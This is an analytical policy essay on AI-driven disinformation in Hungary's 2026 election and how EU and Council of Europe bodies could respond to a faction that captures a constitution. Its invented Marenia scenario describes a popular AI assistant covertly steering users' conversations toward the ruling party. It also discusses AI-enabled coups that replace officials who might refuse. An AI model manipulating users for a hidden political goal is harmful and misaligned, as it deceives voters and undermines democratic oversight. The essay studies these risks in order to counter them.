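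### Leaving the decision to domestic judges

Romania's constitutional court could annul the election because its judges did not answer to the candidate they stopped. A governing party may have chosen the judges who would hear a complaint about its victory, as Fidesz had in Hungary. Annulment therefore works better against a newcomer than against a government trying to gain or keep a supermajority.

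A government could also use annulment against its opponents. During Hungary's 2026 campaign, Orbán's government made unsubstantiated claims of foreign interference, according to the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Hungary's parliamentary elections* (2026). Orbán conceded defeat, so it remains unknown whether Hungarian judges would have considered such claims as grounds for annulment. A government less willing to leave office could cite Romania as a precedent, so outside bodies have good reason to insist on published evidence and a hearing, even when they dislike the winning candidate.

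### Hungary's AI campaign

Fidesz's use of AI-generated disinformation exceeded anything an EU country had experienced before, according to Péter Krekó, Demény and other Hungarian researchers in *Hungary's 2026 Election*. Much of it came openly from the governing side. In January the party's Budapest branch posted an AI-generated video of a Hungarian soldier being executed in a war while his daughter waited for him at home. The National Resistance Movement, a group supporting Fidesz, made another video, in which Ursula von der Leyen telephoned Péter Magyar and ordered him to send money to Ukraine. Orbán's Facebook page shared it. One of the group's founders was a candidate on Fidesz's list, according to EDMO's *The Endgame for Hungary* (2026), a brief based on the work of the Hungarian fact-checking site Lakmusz.

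The origin of other videos is less clear. *Influence Campaign on TikTok Uses AI Videos to Boost Hungary's Orbán* (Lee and Roache, 2026) identified 34 anonymous TikTok accounts whose videos had about 10 million views. Some videos featured invented news presenters, and others featured talking animals. Twenty-two of the accounts had appeared within two days in January, which suggests coordination, but Lee and Roache could not trace who ran them. Two days before the vote, Lakmusz's *A very busy week with political ads worth 2 million forints* described a network of 63 TikTok accounts and 17 Facebook pages with at least 3,000 videos. About half of the pages in its first search followed a channel linked to a pro-government celebrity and a journalist at a pro-government newspaper. This suggests that Fidesz supporters were involved but does not prove who ran the network.

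Russian groups took part too, but on a smaller scale. Fake news sites linked to one of them accused a priest who had criticised Orbán of paedophilia, and a Tisza politician of recruiting soldiers for Ukraine. Advertisements for these stories reached about 100,000 Facebook users, but the mainstream media did not pick them up. Orbán's opponents also used AI videos. One media outlet published a series that echoed an opposition party's demand to end postal voting from abroad. However, EDMO found nothing on the opposition side comparable in volume to the videos supporting Orbán.

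### Platforms and observers

Google and Meta, which owns Facebook, stopped accepting political advertisements in the EU in autumn 2025, because a new EU law required them to be clearly labelled and to identify their sponsor. The National Resistance Movement still spent at least €62,000 on political advertisements on Meta's services in the month after the ban. Meta usually removed such advertisements, but often only after they had reached hundreds of thousands of people or more, and the same advertiser could post them again. One newly created profile, which used a picture of a young Russian businessman, spent just over 2 million forints (about €5,000) and reached more than 7 million users.

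The ban reduced political advertising overall. TikTok banned the accounts that Lee and Roache had reported, and said that in four months it had removed four networks targeting Hungarian politics. But new accounts kept replacing the ones it deleted, and the Facebook pages Lakmusz had found stayed online almost without interruption.

ODIHR, the OSCE's election office, was concerned about domestic AI videos before the vote. Its *Interim Report* (2026) also notes that a rapid response system, through which fact-checkers and civil society groups can alert platforms to harmful content, began operating on 16 March. That was less than four weeks before polling day and months after the first videos had appeared. The day after the election, international observers criticised the use of generative AI for domestic disinformation, but observers cannot order anyone to stop such abuses.

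### What Fidesz's defeat can show

Fidesz lost the election by almost 15 percentage points. Its defeat shows that a large supply of AI videos does not guarantee victory, even with a government's money and friendly media behind it. Nobody knows how Fidesz would have done without the videos, so they may still have had an effect.

A telephone survey of 1,000 adults by the research institute Political Capital in late March gives some idea of the videos' reach. Krekó and colleagues report that 73 per cent of respondents had seen AI-generated content on social media, and 37 per cent said that it had misled them at some point. Ninety per cent considered such methods in politics entirely unacceptable. EDMO thought most of the videos too obviously artificial to deceive many people, but warned that they could still stir strong emotions. The two accounts are compatible if a minority of realistic videos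 caused most of the deception. One such video, posted by Fidesz's campaign director, showed Magyar describing a pension policy in words he never spoke.

Hungarians do not seem to have accepted the videos' main message. The share who saw an immediate threat of war fell from 46 per cent in 2025 to 29 per cent in 2026, according to Political Capital. Fidesz published two to three times as much as Tisza on some platforms, but Magyar's 50 most popular Facebook posts attracted 4.8 million interactions, compared with 2.8 million for Orbán's. Magyar was a trusted challenger who could answer false claims himself, and voters seemed to be growing tired of the government's disinformation. A newer party with a popular leader might benefit more from the same tools.

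The Hungarian campaign also involved only one use of AI, the mass production of videos for social media. It offers little evidence about systems that converse with individual voters and adapt their arguments to each one, which researchers have studied in experiments. Orbán's wide defeat also does not rule out effects of a few percentage points. Tisza won only eight seats more than it needed for a two-thirds majority, so persuasion far too weak to save Orbán could still have determined whether Magyar could amend the constitution.

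## A faction that reaches the amendment threshold with AI

Nobody has shown that a party gained the power to amend a constitution through an AI advantage, so this section tests the guarantors against an imagined case. The EU member state of Marenia and its parties, election and amendment are all invented. The evidence cited for each step is real, but much stronger for some steps than for others.

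### Marenia, an invented member state

Marenia resembles Hungary in size and institutions. Its GDP is €200 billion, about 5 million people vote, and parliament has 200 members, roughly half of them from single-member constituencies. An amendment needs 134 votes in a single ballot, with no referendum.

The Renewal party leads a coalition government and faces an election in May 2027. Its backers own the company that makes the country's most popular AI assistant, which people use for homework, tax forms and recipes. The company trained the model itself. The opposition parties rent models from foreign suppliers that forbid using them to canvass voters.

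Renewal would win 47 per cent of the vote and 127 seats after an ordinary campaign. But in the last month the assistant steers conversations towards politics and argues for the party. Renewal gains another 1.5 points, mostly from its main rival, which wins it eight more close constituencies and brings its total to 135 seats.

Renewal publishes an amendment on 1 June and passes it on 22 June. From then on, the party alone appoints the election authority, and the constitutional court may review amendments only to check whether parliament followed the correct procedure. Future amendments will need the votes of three-quarters of the members, so a successor with a majority as large as Renewal's could not undo any of this. When outsiders object, the government replies that it obeyed the constitution, and it leaves the amendment unchanged.

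### Winning the last eight seats

Persuasion is the part of the scenario with the best available evidence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people across four experiments. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI model.

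Compared with a chat on a neutral subject, random members of the public moved opinions by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and elite debaters by 8.3. AI models moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters and 5.9 more than the canvassers, or about 13 points in total. Of the people who began by opposing a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI model, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the various groups of human persuaders.

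The models seem to be more persuasive than the debaters because they supply more information. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the lead over the best debaters disappeared. Persuasion rose with the number of checkable claims, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. An earlier study by Hackenburg's group, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), had already found that supplying information was the most effective strategy.

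Changing a vote may be harder than changing an opinion about a policy. *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) came closer to Marenia's case by studying the 2024 American election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. The models argued for one of the two leading candidates and shifted preferences by more than traditional video adverts usually do. Participants knew that the model would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so it is unclear how well the result applies to a real campaign.

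Renewal's extra 1.5 points amount to 75,000 votes. It could win them by reaching 1.5 million voters, 30 per cent of the total, and changing the vote of one in 20. Both the reach and the rate of persuasion are assumptions, and the reach is more doubtful. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, and they warn that conversations as long as those in their study are hard to reproduce outside a survey. If only 150,000 people discussed politics with the assistant, Renewal would gain 7,500 votes, probably too few to take eight constituencies. A popular assistant already has 1.5 million willing listeners, though an ordinary campaign chatbot would struggle to find that many.

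Human canvassers could in principle hold as many conversations. At 14 minutes each, 1.5 million conversations would take 350,000 hours, which about 1,460 people could cover by working eight hours a day for 30 days. A well-organised party might find that many volunteers, but based on the experiments' averages, each conversation would move opinions only about half as far as one with an AI.

The effect also fades. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, they found that the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. This makes permanent mass conversion less of a worry, but it does not help Marenia's opposition, because voters have to stay persuaded only until polling day. The seats last four years, and the amendment may last much longer.

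Renewal's advantage depends on its rivals lacking equally good models. The models in the experiments were commercial products, so the technology is not scarce. If every party could use it, their efforts might largely cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that power could then pass to the suppliers, who can decide which positions their models will argue for. In Marenia, the supplier supports Renewal.

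Marenia's opposition could ask judges to annul the election, but as in Romania it would have to prove a serious breach of some rule, such as undeclared campaign support. Proof would be harder to find than in Romania, where journalists could watch the TikTok videos and count the accounts that posted them, because only the company and each user can see a private conversation.

### Amending within weeks

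Renewal does not need AI to amend the constitution quickly. Hungary's majority took three weeks in 2026, and El Salvador's assembly took less than four hours in 2025.

AI could matter more in the months that follow. A new constitutional order needs dozens of statutes, budgets and appointments before it works, and Fidesz spent most of 2011 preparing its own. The scenario assumes that Renewal has AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) that can draft the statutes, find conflicts with existing law and search public records for loyal candidates. If the agents finish in a few weeks, Renewal shortens the period when outside pressure tends to work best. Poland reinstated its Supreme Court judges in 2018 partly because the government had not yet replaced them and had little to undo.

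### Fewer people who can refuse

A government that defies outside courts needs other people to cooperate. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that even dictators rely on others, because military force requires soldiers and government requires civil servants. They argue that AI could weaken this check by replacing people who might refuse. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of advanced AI projects are the most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup, and that one could happen in an established democracy.

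Their report concerns AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. Renewal could use much less capable systems, because it only has to keep a tax office, a prosecution service and an election authority running while some of their staff object. Software that sorts complaints, drafts decisions and checks candidates' papers would let Renewal dismiss the objectors without stopping the offices' work.

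Losing these people would also weaken the external guarantors, because much of what the European courts know about a captured state comes from people inside it. Polish judges risked punishment to refer questions to the Court of Justice, and András Baka challenged his dismissal at the European Court of Human Rights. An automated case-handling system would not bring such matters to either court unless someone designed it to.

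This is still the most speculative step. The law reserves the posts of judges and senior officials for people, and a party with 135 seats can appoint its friends to them, as Fidesz did. But loyal appointees need staff, and any employee can leak a document or refuse an order. Automation would reduce the number of people who could do either, though nobody knows by how much.

### The guarantors' timetable

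The table applies the pace of earlier cases to Marenia's amendment of 22 June 2027, on the generous assumption that the guarantor begins work immediately.

| Response | Precedent | Time taken | Date in Marenia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venice Commission opinion | Polish law on the Constitutional Tribunal, 2015–16 | Under 3 months from the vote | September 2027 |
| Interim order from the Court of Justice | Polish Supreme Court judges, 2018 | Under 4 months from their retirement | October 2027 |
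| Suspension of EU funds under the Conditionality Regulation | Hungary, 2022 | Almost 8 months from the start of the procedure | February 2028 |
| Expedited judgment from the Court of Justice | Hungarian judges' retirement age, 2012 | Under 10 months from the first formal letter | April 2028 |
| Strasbourg judgment | András Baka, 2012–16 | Almost 4½ years from the loss of his post | December 2031 |
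| Judgment on Article 2 values | Hungarian child protection law, 2021–26 | 4 years and 10 months from the vote | April 2032 |
| Article 7 finding of a clear risk | Hungary, since 2018 | No vote in eight years | None |

Hungary took three weeks to turn a draft into an amendment in 2026. The Court of Justice gave its Article 2 judgment nearly five years after Hungary's parliament passed the law at issue. Comparing the two is a little unfair to the Court, because the European Commission took 18 months of that time to sue, and because the case was an ordinary lawsuit while the bill was rushed.

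Marenia's next national election is due in May 2031. A guarantor that matched the fastest precedents could act more than three years before then, but too late to stop Renewal from filling the election authority. The interim order is the most promising of these responses because it could suspend the amendment while the case continued. In 2018 the Court issued one 17 days after the Commission sued. Before it sues, the Commission must write to the state and give it a chance to answer, so most of the delay occurs before a judge sees the case.

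The 2018 order also rested on a treaty duty that the Court had already recognised. Marenia's amendment concerns an election authority, and no one knows whether the Court would find that this alone seriously breaches the EU's values. The removal of the constitutional court's power to review amendments gives the Commission a stronger argument, since the Court confirmed in its 2025 ruling on Poland that the duty to maintain independent courts extends to constitutional courts. But removing that power is different from filling a court with irregularly appointed judges, so even this argument might fail.

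Withholding money raises a similar problem. The Conditionality Regulation protects the EU budget, which a biased election authority does not obviously threaten. The Commission could more easily withhold cohesion funds on the ground that Marenia was not respecting the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. It would not need a vote of the member states, but it would have to show which Charter right was at risk.

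### When defiance pays

A simple inequality shows how speed, certainty and money combine. A government that cares only about its own advantage will defy the guarantors when

G > p × C

G is the gain from defiance, measured as the largest loss the faction would let the country bear to keep its amendment, in per cent of one year's GDP. The probability that the EU imposes a sanction is p. C is the cost of that sanction, discounted because politicians care less about later losses.

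The first calculation uses these assumptions:

- The sanction stops EU funds worth 2.3 per cent of GDP a year. This is Hungary's €32.3 billion spread over seven years and divided by a GDP of €200 billion. It assumes that the EU budget after 2027 is equally generous, and it counts recovery loans as if they were grants.
- The sanction has an even chance of happening, so p is 0.5.
- It starts a year after the amendment, and Marenia loses the money in the second, third and fourth years. The faction does not look beyond the next election.
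- The faction discounts future losses at 10 per cent a year.
- Marenia never recovers the money, and the loss has no further effect on its economy.

A loss of 2.3 per cent of GDP in each of those years has a discounted cost of 2.3 × (0.826 + 0.751 + 0.683), or 5.2 per cent of one year's GDP. Because the chance of a sanction is even, the expected cost is half that, 2.6 per cent or €5.2 billion. Renewal will defy the EU if it values its amendment at more than this.

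In the second calculation, Marenia earns AI income of 2 per cent of GDP a year, €4 billion, in taxes and dividends from Renewal's friends at the AI company, and uses it to replace lost EU funds. This sum is large for a small country and is purely an assumption. It reduces the yearly loss to 0.3 per cent of GDP, the discounted cost to 0.7 per cent and the expected cost to about 0.3 per cent. At that expected cost, defiance is worthwhile for almost any amendment Renewal has good reason to pass.

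| | EU funds only | EU funds mostly replaced by AI income |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly loss | 2.3% of GDP | 0.3% of GDP |
| Discounted cost over three years (C) | 5.2% | 0.7% |
| Probability of a sanction (p) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected cost (p × C) | 2.6% | 0.3% |

Hungary's history suggests that 2.6 per cent may already be too little to deter a government. Orbán went without most of the frozen money for more than three years after the sanction was certain. He may have hoped to bargain for the rest, as he had already recovered €10.2 billion in 2023. Still, his choice implies that his party highly valued what it would have had to give up.

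The second calculation probably exaggerates the effect of AI income. If the company would have paid the €4 billion anyway, Marenia is still poorer by 2.3 per cent of GDP each year than it would be with both sources of money. AI income only makes that loss easier to bear, because the government can keep building roads and paying contractors.

A bigger weakness of the model is that it counts the country's loss as the party's. The country loses the €5.2 billion, while ministers suffer mainly if voters blame them for it. The elections in Poland in 2023 and Hungary in 2026 suggest that frozen funds can help an opposition, so a sanction may also reduce G by making the party less certain to stay in office and benefit from its amendment. Marenia's opposition could expect less of this help, because Renewal controls both the election authority and an assistant that can tell millions of people that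 Brussels is to blame for the missing money.

### Outside bodies with AI of their own

The external guarantors can use AI too. A model could compare a draft amendment with the existing constitution, other European constitutions and every earlier Venice Commission opinion, and flag a clause that lets one party appoint the election authority. Marenia's draft was public for three weeks, which is more than enough time for this check.

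The Venice Commission was late in Hungary in 2026 even though it had President Sulyok's questions well before the vote, so slow reading does not explain the delay. The commission adopts most opinions at sessions held a few times a year. AI would make it faster only if the members also agreed to publish preliminary opinions between sessions, with a few of them taking responsibility for the text.

Investigators could also use AI to find networks of accounts that post similar material, a task that took journalists and researchers weeks in Hungary. This would help against mass-produced videos, though it would not reveal who had paid for them. It would find nothing in Marenia, where the persuasion happened in private chats. Auditors there would need the company's records, or they could pose as voters and question the assistant. Several thousand test conversations in the last month of the campaign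 might well have exposed a consistent bias, and guarantors would not have needed Renewal's permission to run them.

A faction that rents its AI is in a weaker position than Renewal, because its supplier can close the account or change the model so that it no longer generates arguments for candidates. A foreign company with customers across Europe might do so quickly to protect its reputation. But this protection depends on the supplier's judgment, and the supplier could also use its control to favour a party. A supplier's control offers no protection against a party that has its own model, or a copy of a freely downloadable one that nobody can switch off remotely.

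### What the EU's AI Act covers

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, gives the Commission direct power over the companies that supply AI models. Its rules on general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, the Commission can ask a provider to comply with its legal duties or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also ask the provider to reduce a risk if an official evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level.

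Under *Article 2*, the EU AI Act applies to providers that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based. It also applies to foreign providers and users of AI systems whose output people use in the EU. Renewal's backers sell their assistant in an EU country, so the Act covers them.

The exemptions in the same article leave considerable gaps:

- The Act does not affect member states' powers over national security, and it does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.
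- It does not cover research and testing before a model's release, or systems and models developed solely for scientific research.
- It exempts free and open-source AI systems, unless they count as high-risk or fall under the Act's rules on prohibited practices or transparency.

Renewal could not credibly describe a household assistant as a national security system, but it might try to describe software that looks for disloyal officials as one. An article on Verfassungsblog notes that national security is hard to distinguish from public security in practice, and that other laws or a future court ruling may narrow the exemption. In the meantime, the government could invoke the exemption to delay inspectors.

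The Act also classes as high-risk any AI system intended to influence how people vote, if voters are directly exposed to its output. EPD's *Intentionality Unlocked*, an analysis by a network of democracy organisations, explains how the Commission's draft guidelines apply this rule. A chatbot built to win support for a candidate counts as high-risk, whoever uses it, and so does AI that targets political advertisements. Tools that plan a campaign's logistics, analyse its donors or generate its material do not.

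General-purpose chatbots are less clearly high-risk. The draft guidelines exclude those with sufficient safeguards against influencing elections, and EPD reads the guidelines as including at least some chatbots without such safeguards. On that reading, the Marenian assistant would become high-risk once its makers told it to campaign. EPD wants the final guidelines to state the rule more clearly. Otherwise, a company could claim that it had designed a helpful assistant that merely happened to mention politics, and the Commission would have to prove intent.

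Marenia will also vote nearly seven months before the rules for election systems apply. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. Those for election systems will apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Even then, a high-risk system will be allowed if its maker assesses and manages the risks before selling it. National authorities will do most of the enforcement, so Marenia's own government could appoint the people who inspect the assistant.

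The Commission's power over general-purpose models is therefore more useful. It does not depend on Marenian officials, and it threatens something Renewal values. If the company earns much of its €4 billion in other EU countries, losing access to those markets would hurt Marenia more than losing EU funds, and the second calculation above would no longer hold. But the Commission may use this power only for the AI Act's purposes. If it restricted a model to punish a constitutional amendment, the company could reasonably ask the Court of Justice to annul the decision. The Commission would need evidence that the model itself endangered elections, preferably in more than one country.

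### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe has drawn up a treaty on how AI affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). By late October it had 21 signatories, but only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*.

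The convention is not yet in force. It takes effect about three months after five signatories ratify it, three of them Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. Even if four more signatories ratified it before the end of 2026, it could not apply until April 2027, a month before Marenia's election.

The convention would add little inside the EU. When the EU ratified it, the EU declared that it would apply the obligations to private companies through the AI Act, so the Act's gaps would largely remain. The convention could matter more in countries outside the EU that have no comparable law. Norway, for instance, has declared that it will apply the convention's obligations directly to private companies. The United States signed the convention in September 2024 but has not ratified it, and China has not signed.

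### The United States and China

The most serious limit on the guarantors is geographical. The leading AI developers are in the United States and China, and no outside court can issue a binding judgment against a faction that captured either state. Neither country belongs to the EU or the Council of Europe. The United States signed the American Convention on Human Rights in 1977 but never ratified it, so the Inter-American Court cannot issue binding judgments against it. No regional human rights court covers China.

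The Venice Commission was the only European guarantor that had the United States as a member. The United States became a full member in April 2013 at its own request. On 7 January 2026, President Donald Trump signed a memorandum ordering withdrawal from bodies he considered contrary to American interests (*Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, Federal Register, 2026). Two days later, the commission's president, Marta Cartabia, said she regretted his decision to begin the withdrawal procedure (Venice Commission, *Public Statements*).

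The Venice Commission's *United States of America* page still listed the country as a member state on 2 December 2026, with an American member and a substitute, and described its withdrawal as announced. The page lists no opinions on the country, so more than twelve years of membership had produced no published advice on the American constitution. The practical loss in Washington is therefore small. VOTA, an electoral law database created with the commission, does not include China in its list of the commission's members and observers.

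The withdrawal may do more damage elsewhere. OC Media reported that Georgia's ruling party, whose laws the commission had criticised, welcomed the American decision as proof that it was right to be hostile to the commission. A government like Renewal's could make the same argument.

Amending the American constitution takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, so a faction there could more easily work through statutes, executive orders and appointments. In China a single party already controls the legislature that amends the constitution. A developer in either country could also supply a European faction with a model that the faction's rivals could not obtain. The Commission could then act against the developer only by restricting its access to the EU market, and the developer might accept losing that access if it had its home government's support or few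 customers in Europe.

### A pause before amendments take effect

One remedy would require a parliament to wait for an outside opinion before it passed an amendment on elections, the courts or the amendment procedure itself. The wait would last, say, 90 days from publication of the final draft, after which parliament could pass the amendment even if the opinion was negative. The wait needs a fixed end because otherwise the Venice Commission could block an amendment by failing to finish its opinion.

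A 90-day pause would have moved Marenia's vote from late June to the end of August. That would have given the opposition time to organise and journalists time to question the assistant, and the Commission could have prepared its lawsuit before the election authority had any members. The pause would not have changed the eight seats, because Renewal would still have had 135 members of parliament even if the effect of the persuasion had faded over the summer.

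The Dutch rule is stronger in this respect, because it requires a general election between two votes on the same text. Renewal would have had to persuade voters a second time, with the amendment as an issue and its opponents forewarned. But the rule slows every reform, including the repair of a captured state. Tisza could not have restored the Constitutional Court's power to review tax laws until after another election. A reasonable compromise might be to require a short pause for all important amendments, and an intervening election only for those that raise the amendment threshold or lengthen terms of office.

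Either rule needs protection against its own repeal. Hungary's old four-fifths rule on drafting a new constitution had none. A pause written into Marenia's constitution must therefore also apply to amendments that would abolish the pause. It would be safer in EU law, which no national parliament can repeal. The EU could require a pause from countries that want to join, or make it a condition of funding under the national plans proposed for 2028–2034. Imposing it on existing members without tying it to funding would probably take a treaty amendment, which needs every government's consent.

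Governments would object that they sometimes have to act fast. In 2026 Tisza faced a 31 August EU deadline for €10 billion, and a 90-day pause from its 22 June draft would have lasted until 20 September. An exception for emergencies would avoid this delay, but the risk of abuse would be a worse problem, since Fidesz introduced its 2020 electoral changes during a state of emergency. It would be better for the EU to extend its deadline whenever the pause causes the delay.

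A majority could also obey the pause and use ordinary statutes in the meantime, as Law and Justice did throughout its time in office, so the remedy deals with only one route to capture. But it imposes little burden, leaves the final decision with elected members, and applies equally to parties that want to repair a constitution and those that want to capture it.

### Sanctions that start automatically

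Automatic sanctions would raise p in the inequality and bring C forward. If the chance of losing EU funds rose from 50 to 90 per cent and nothing else changed, Renewal's expected cost would rise from 2.6 to 4.7 per cent of GDP. If the loss also began in the first year, the cost would reach 6.6 per cent, more than doubling the deterrent without the EU withholding a larger sum in any one year.

Making the sanction automatic would not make up for the EU having little to withhold. If AI income replaced most of the EU funds, the automatic sanction would have an expected cost of only 0.9 per cent of GDP, less than the slow and uncertain sanction in the first calculation. Against a faction with its own AI company, the EU would have to rely on access to its market, on court orders that domestic officials still obey, and on voters.

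The sanction's trigger matters more than its amount. "Democracy has declined" is too vague a trigger for an automatic sanction, because somebody would have to decide whether it was true. A missed date is much easier to establish. The EU could suspend a fixed share of payments if a parliament passed an amendment before the pause had ended, or if a state had not carried out an interim order of the Court of Justice within 30 days. The suspension would end as soon as the state complied.

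This design would also remove some of the bargaining that weakened the freeze on Hungary's funds. Orbán could trade his veto on aid to Ukraine for money because the Commission and the other governments could choose when to pay. Under this design, they could still agree to change the law, but they could not quietly decide, the day before a summit, that the condition had been met.

Automatic rules make mistakes that a sensible official would avoid. They would penalise a democratic government that missed a deadline in a real emergency, and spare a careful faction that waited 90 days and then passed the same amendment. The people who lose the money may also have voted against the government. These are good reasons to withhold a small share of payments at first, perhaps a tenth, and increase it with each month of defiance. Renewal would then start losing money before it had filled the election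 authority, while an honest government could correct its error after losing little.

The EU would still need a legal basis. The Court upheld the Conditionality Regulation because it protects the budget, and a penalty for amending a constitution too quickly looks much more like an attempt to bypass Article 7. A sanction tied to the Court's own orders has a better chance of being upheld, since the Court has already fined Poland for ignoring one, though more than three months passed between the order and the fine. A rule that set the fine in the order itself, payable from the first day of noncompliance, would not require a finding about democracy or a vote by other governments.
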